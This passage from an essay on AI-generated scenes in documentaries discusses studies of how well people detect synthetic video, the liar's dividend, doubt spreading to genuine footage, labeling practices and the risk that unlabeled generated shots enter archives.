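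This only helps viewers who know where a video came from and judge its source well. In March 2024 the Israeli presenter Jonny Gould posted what he alleged was a recording of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan. Investigators found that it was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined the comments and found that only 10.3 percent mentioned the use of AI. Commenters mostly judged the recording by its source and by whether it suited their politics. These are social cues of the kind Habgood-Coote would expect people to use, but they aren't especially good ones.

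Relying on institutions also disadvantages people without institutional backing. Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality against Black Americans let marginalized people confront a public that hadn't believed them. If viewers begin to trust only footage that a known outlet vouches for, bystanders with phones will be hurt more than broadcasters.

### How well people tell synthetic video from real

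Recent tests suggest that viewers do a little better than assumed in the bribery example. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used silent five-second clips of one person speaking, which resemble documentary interviews. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used footage of crises. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) tested 225 people, nearly all undergraduates, on AI-manipulated clips. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) showed 87 people film, historical and nature scenes.

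| Study | Synthetic clips correctly identified | Real clips correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 60.3% | 71.9% |
| *Reality Perception Gap* | 44.5% | 66.9% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 64% |

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether 973 Americans could tell AI-generated videos of everyday scenes from human-made ones in November 2025. Participants were right 62.5 percent of the time, and they overestimated how their skill ranked against other people's by about 13 percentile points. Those who were too certain of their individual judgments tended to judge more videos to be human-made and were more willing to share them.

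In the study by Shykula's team, people judged 76 percent of the real clips and 47.4 percent of the synthetic ones to be real. At these rates, looking carefully at a clip adds little. Someone who starts out thinking a clip is equally likely to be real or synthetic, and then decides that it looks real, should be only about 62 percent confident that it is. In the 5 percent row of the bribery table, the same judgment would raise confidence in the official's guilt from 31 to 42 percent. Software does not yet solve the problem. One detector that scored 94.3 on an earlier benchmark scored 49.8 on the new clips, where guessing would score 50.

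Participants in the four studies also called real clips synthetic between 23 and 36 percent of the time. These rates probably overstate everyday suspicion, because the researchers had asked participants to look for fakes. An eye-tracking study, *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), found that whether a video was real did not significantly affect where people looked, but people asked to judge authenticity searched for anomalies. By the averages from Sarfraz's team, participants answered "AI" slightly less than half the time, although the team concludes that people lean toward assuming that clips are synthetic.

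### The liar's dividend

When viewers reject this much genuine footage, a guilty person may benefit from dismissing a real recording as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as fake. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some watched the video while others read a transcript. Some participants then saw an invented reply in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. One version of the reply emphasized how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

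Replying to written reports by stressing uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and replying by blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they wouldn't support the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent.

In February 2021, neither stressing uncertainty nor blaming opponents worked against video. When the team repeated the experiment in November 2022, stressing uncertainty still failed, but blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent between the two experiments, so growing awareness may explain the change. The change may also reflect the midterm elections, which had just taken place, or the team's recruitment of participants from a different website.

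These results suggest that in 2022 people still mostly held politicians to account for conduct caught on video. They are weak evidence about 2026, because the team collected the data before ordinary people could generate realistic video on a phone. The wording of the replies may also explain part of the gap between text and video. The reply to a written story only denied it, whereas the reply to a video alleged that somebody had gone to the trouble of making a deepfake.

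Not all of the liar's dividend comes from AI. In an experiment using written reports of scandals, claiming that a story was misinformation worked better for politicians than apologizing, but not significantly better than a plain denial, which was an option long before AI-generated video.

Falsely claiming in court that a recording is fake can help a defendant without convincing anybody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander at the International Criminal Court who is shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order and says that somebody cloned the audio. Even if the judges don't believe him, he may delay the case and force the other side into a costly dispute between experts.

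### Whether synthetic video makes people doubt genuine video

The liar's dividend depends on someone falsely dismissing real footage as fake, but genuine footage might also lose credibility simply because people have seen so much synthetic video. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) examined how realistic AI clips affect people's perception of human-made clips they see afterwards. They found that the AI clips disrupted confidence in authentic ones, and that the group exposed to AI reported more doubt "despite clear disclosure".

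This finding suggests that documentary makers may not be able to protect trust in real scenes by labeling the synthetic ones. But Wolf's team studied social feeds, where AI clips and human-made clips follow one another quickly. The effect may be weaker in a film whose director explains what each scene is.

Doubt about pictures can also send people toward sources they trust. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Campante, Durante and colleagues, reports a field experiment that showed some readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung how hard it is to tell AI images from real ones. Their trust in news fell by 0.1 standard deviations, and their trust in the newspaper itself also fell. Yet their daily visits to its site rose by 2.5 percent immediately afterwards, and five months later the paper had lost about a third fewer subscribers in this group. The readers trusted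 news less but valued a reputable source more, much as Habgood-Coote's account would predict. However, they already read a respected paper, and people who don't may just believe less.

### Whether labeled documentary scenes add to the damage

Documentaries contain few AI-generated scenes compared with the billions of AI clips on social platforms, and most documentary makers want viewers to know what they are watching. These scenes could still affect trust in video as evidence more than their number suggests, because people expect documentaries to be reliable.

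Labeled scenes may make realistic fakes seem normal, and audiences used to seeing generated footage of real people in serious films may stop paying attention to the labels. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) collected comments from users of Sora, where all the videos are synthetic. One wrote, "Genuinely forgot I was watching Sora and thought this was real." Such comments may partly be praise for a clip. But if people can forget they are watching AI video on an app devoted to it, they can also forget a film's caption after it leaves the screen.

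Disclosing the use of AI may also help liars. Suppose a film contains a generated reenactment and a genuine secret recording of a minister taking money. If the credits carry only a general notice, the minister can point out that the filmmakers admit to using AI, which gives him a better excuse than he would have if the film had no synthetic scenes. The filmmakers can weaken this excuse by labeling each generated shot, identifying the secret recording as genuine, and letting other journalists examine the original file.

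Consistent labels might teach viewers to ask how a scene was made. Some Sora users were already asking why the videos they saw didn't carry the app's name. Newspaper readers came to trust news photographs after the profession publicly condemned faking them. Documentary makers who always label AI-generated scenes could give audiences a similar reason to trust their unlabeled shots.

Viewers who learn to look for a label from films that label AI-generated footage may become less suspicious of other videos that lack one. This is the implied truth effect, and it is a risk because the makers of deceptive videos don't label them. It would be safer for viewers to learn which filmmakers and broadcasters label reliably than to learn that fakes have labels.

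For people watching the original film, the arguments for and against generated scenes seem about equally strong, and any effect on their trust in other videos is probably small. The stronger argument against generated scenes concerns people who see the footage years later.

### Generated scenes in the archive

The Archival Producers Alliance has warned that generated footage will spread from film to film as documentaries reuse material from earlier ones. Ordinary production habits make that easy. Producers often deliver a copy of a program without on-screen text so that foreign broadcasters can add their own, and a label that exists only as a caption will be missing from that copy. An archive may then catalog the program shot by shot, and a researcher who finds "family argument, kitchen, 2009" has no reason to suspect that a video model generated the shot. She could find out from provenance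 metadata, but only if every intervening copy preserved it.

The overall share of synthetic material in an archive would be a poor guide to the risk. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 clips of a city in the 1960s, and 50 are generated scenes that have lost their labels. Only half a percent of the collection is synthetic, but filmmakers generate scenes of events that nobody filmed. A researcher looking for footage of an unfilmed meeting might therefore find three clips, all synthetic. If one film had borrowed from another, the clips would seem to corroborate one another.

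Viewers are also poor at spotting historical fakes. Sarfraz's team tested outpainting, in which AI extends a picture beyond its edges, as a producer might do to fit old footage to a widescreen format. Participants identified outpainted clips as AI 32 percent of the time in historical scenes, compared with 61 percent in nature scenes. The historical category had only two outpainted clips, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it gives no reason to think that future researchers will catch what the catalog misses.

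Experts can make such mistakes without AI. Sixty years after Appert made his montages of the Paris Commune, a historian took them for real photographs of staged events. *Mighty Times* used footage of the Watts riot to depict Birmingham. An archive can reduce the risk of confusion by storing the production's cue sheet with the film and marking generated shots in its catalog, but the director can't ensure that every later owner will do so.

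### A harm that consent and labels may not remove

Maria's consent and an honest label meet the director's obligations to her and to the film's audience, but they don't protect people who have never heard of the film and need strangers to believe a genuine recording. If generated scenes have made people doubt such videos, a woman who films an assault on her phone is less likely to be believed, though she never consented to that harm and Maria couldn't consent for her.

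In a philosophical thought experiment, a driver passes through a district full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. He correctly believes it is a barn, but he could so easily have been wrong that many philosophers deny he knows it. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues that sophisticated deepfakes could undermine knowledge from video in the same way. Even a viewer who has never seen a deepfake might watch a genuine recording, believe it, and still not know that the event happened, because a convincing fake could easily have been there instead.

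A labeled AI-generated scene doesn't mislead viewers who read the label. A columnist in UnHerd (2023) made a similar point about deepfakes in general, warning that without "clear and reliable signposting" people may stop trusting anything they see. But a scene can lose its label. If filmmakers made 5,000 labeled scenes, and each had a 2 percent chance of later circulating widely as a real recording, about 100 would do so. Yet each director could truthfully say that her own scene would almost certainly do no harm, that its subject had agreed, and that the label was honest. Like pollution, the damage comes from many contributions that are each too small to notice.

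One objection to the collective argument is that it would also condemn feature films and satire, which circulate realistic invented images but which few people want to ban. But a documentary scene that shows a real person's face at a real event is much more likely to be mistaken for a record of that event, and archives have more reason to keep it as one. Another objection is that documentaries also support trust in video as evidence, by finding genuine recordings and explaining where they came from. A film with one generated scene and an hour of carefully sourced footage may do more good than harm. Nobody has measured either effect, so the collective argument doesn't establish that every such film does net damage.

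It does give filmmakers a reason to prefer some techniques to others, even when the subject has agreed and the film carries a label. A drawing of Maria's brother will still look like a drawing, and an actor will still have a different face, after somebody crops the scene, reposts it or files it in an archive. A photorealistic scene with his own face could be mistaken for real footage, so it could still mislead strangers even if everyone involved in the film is satisfied with it.
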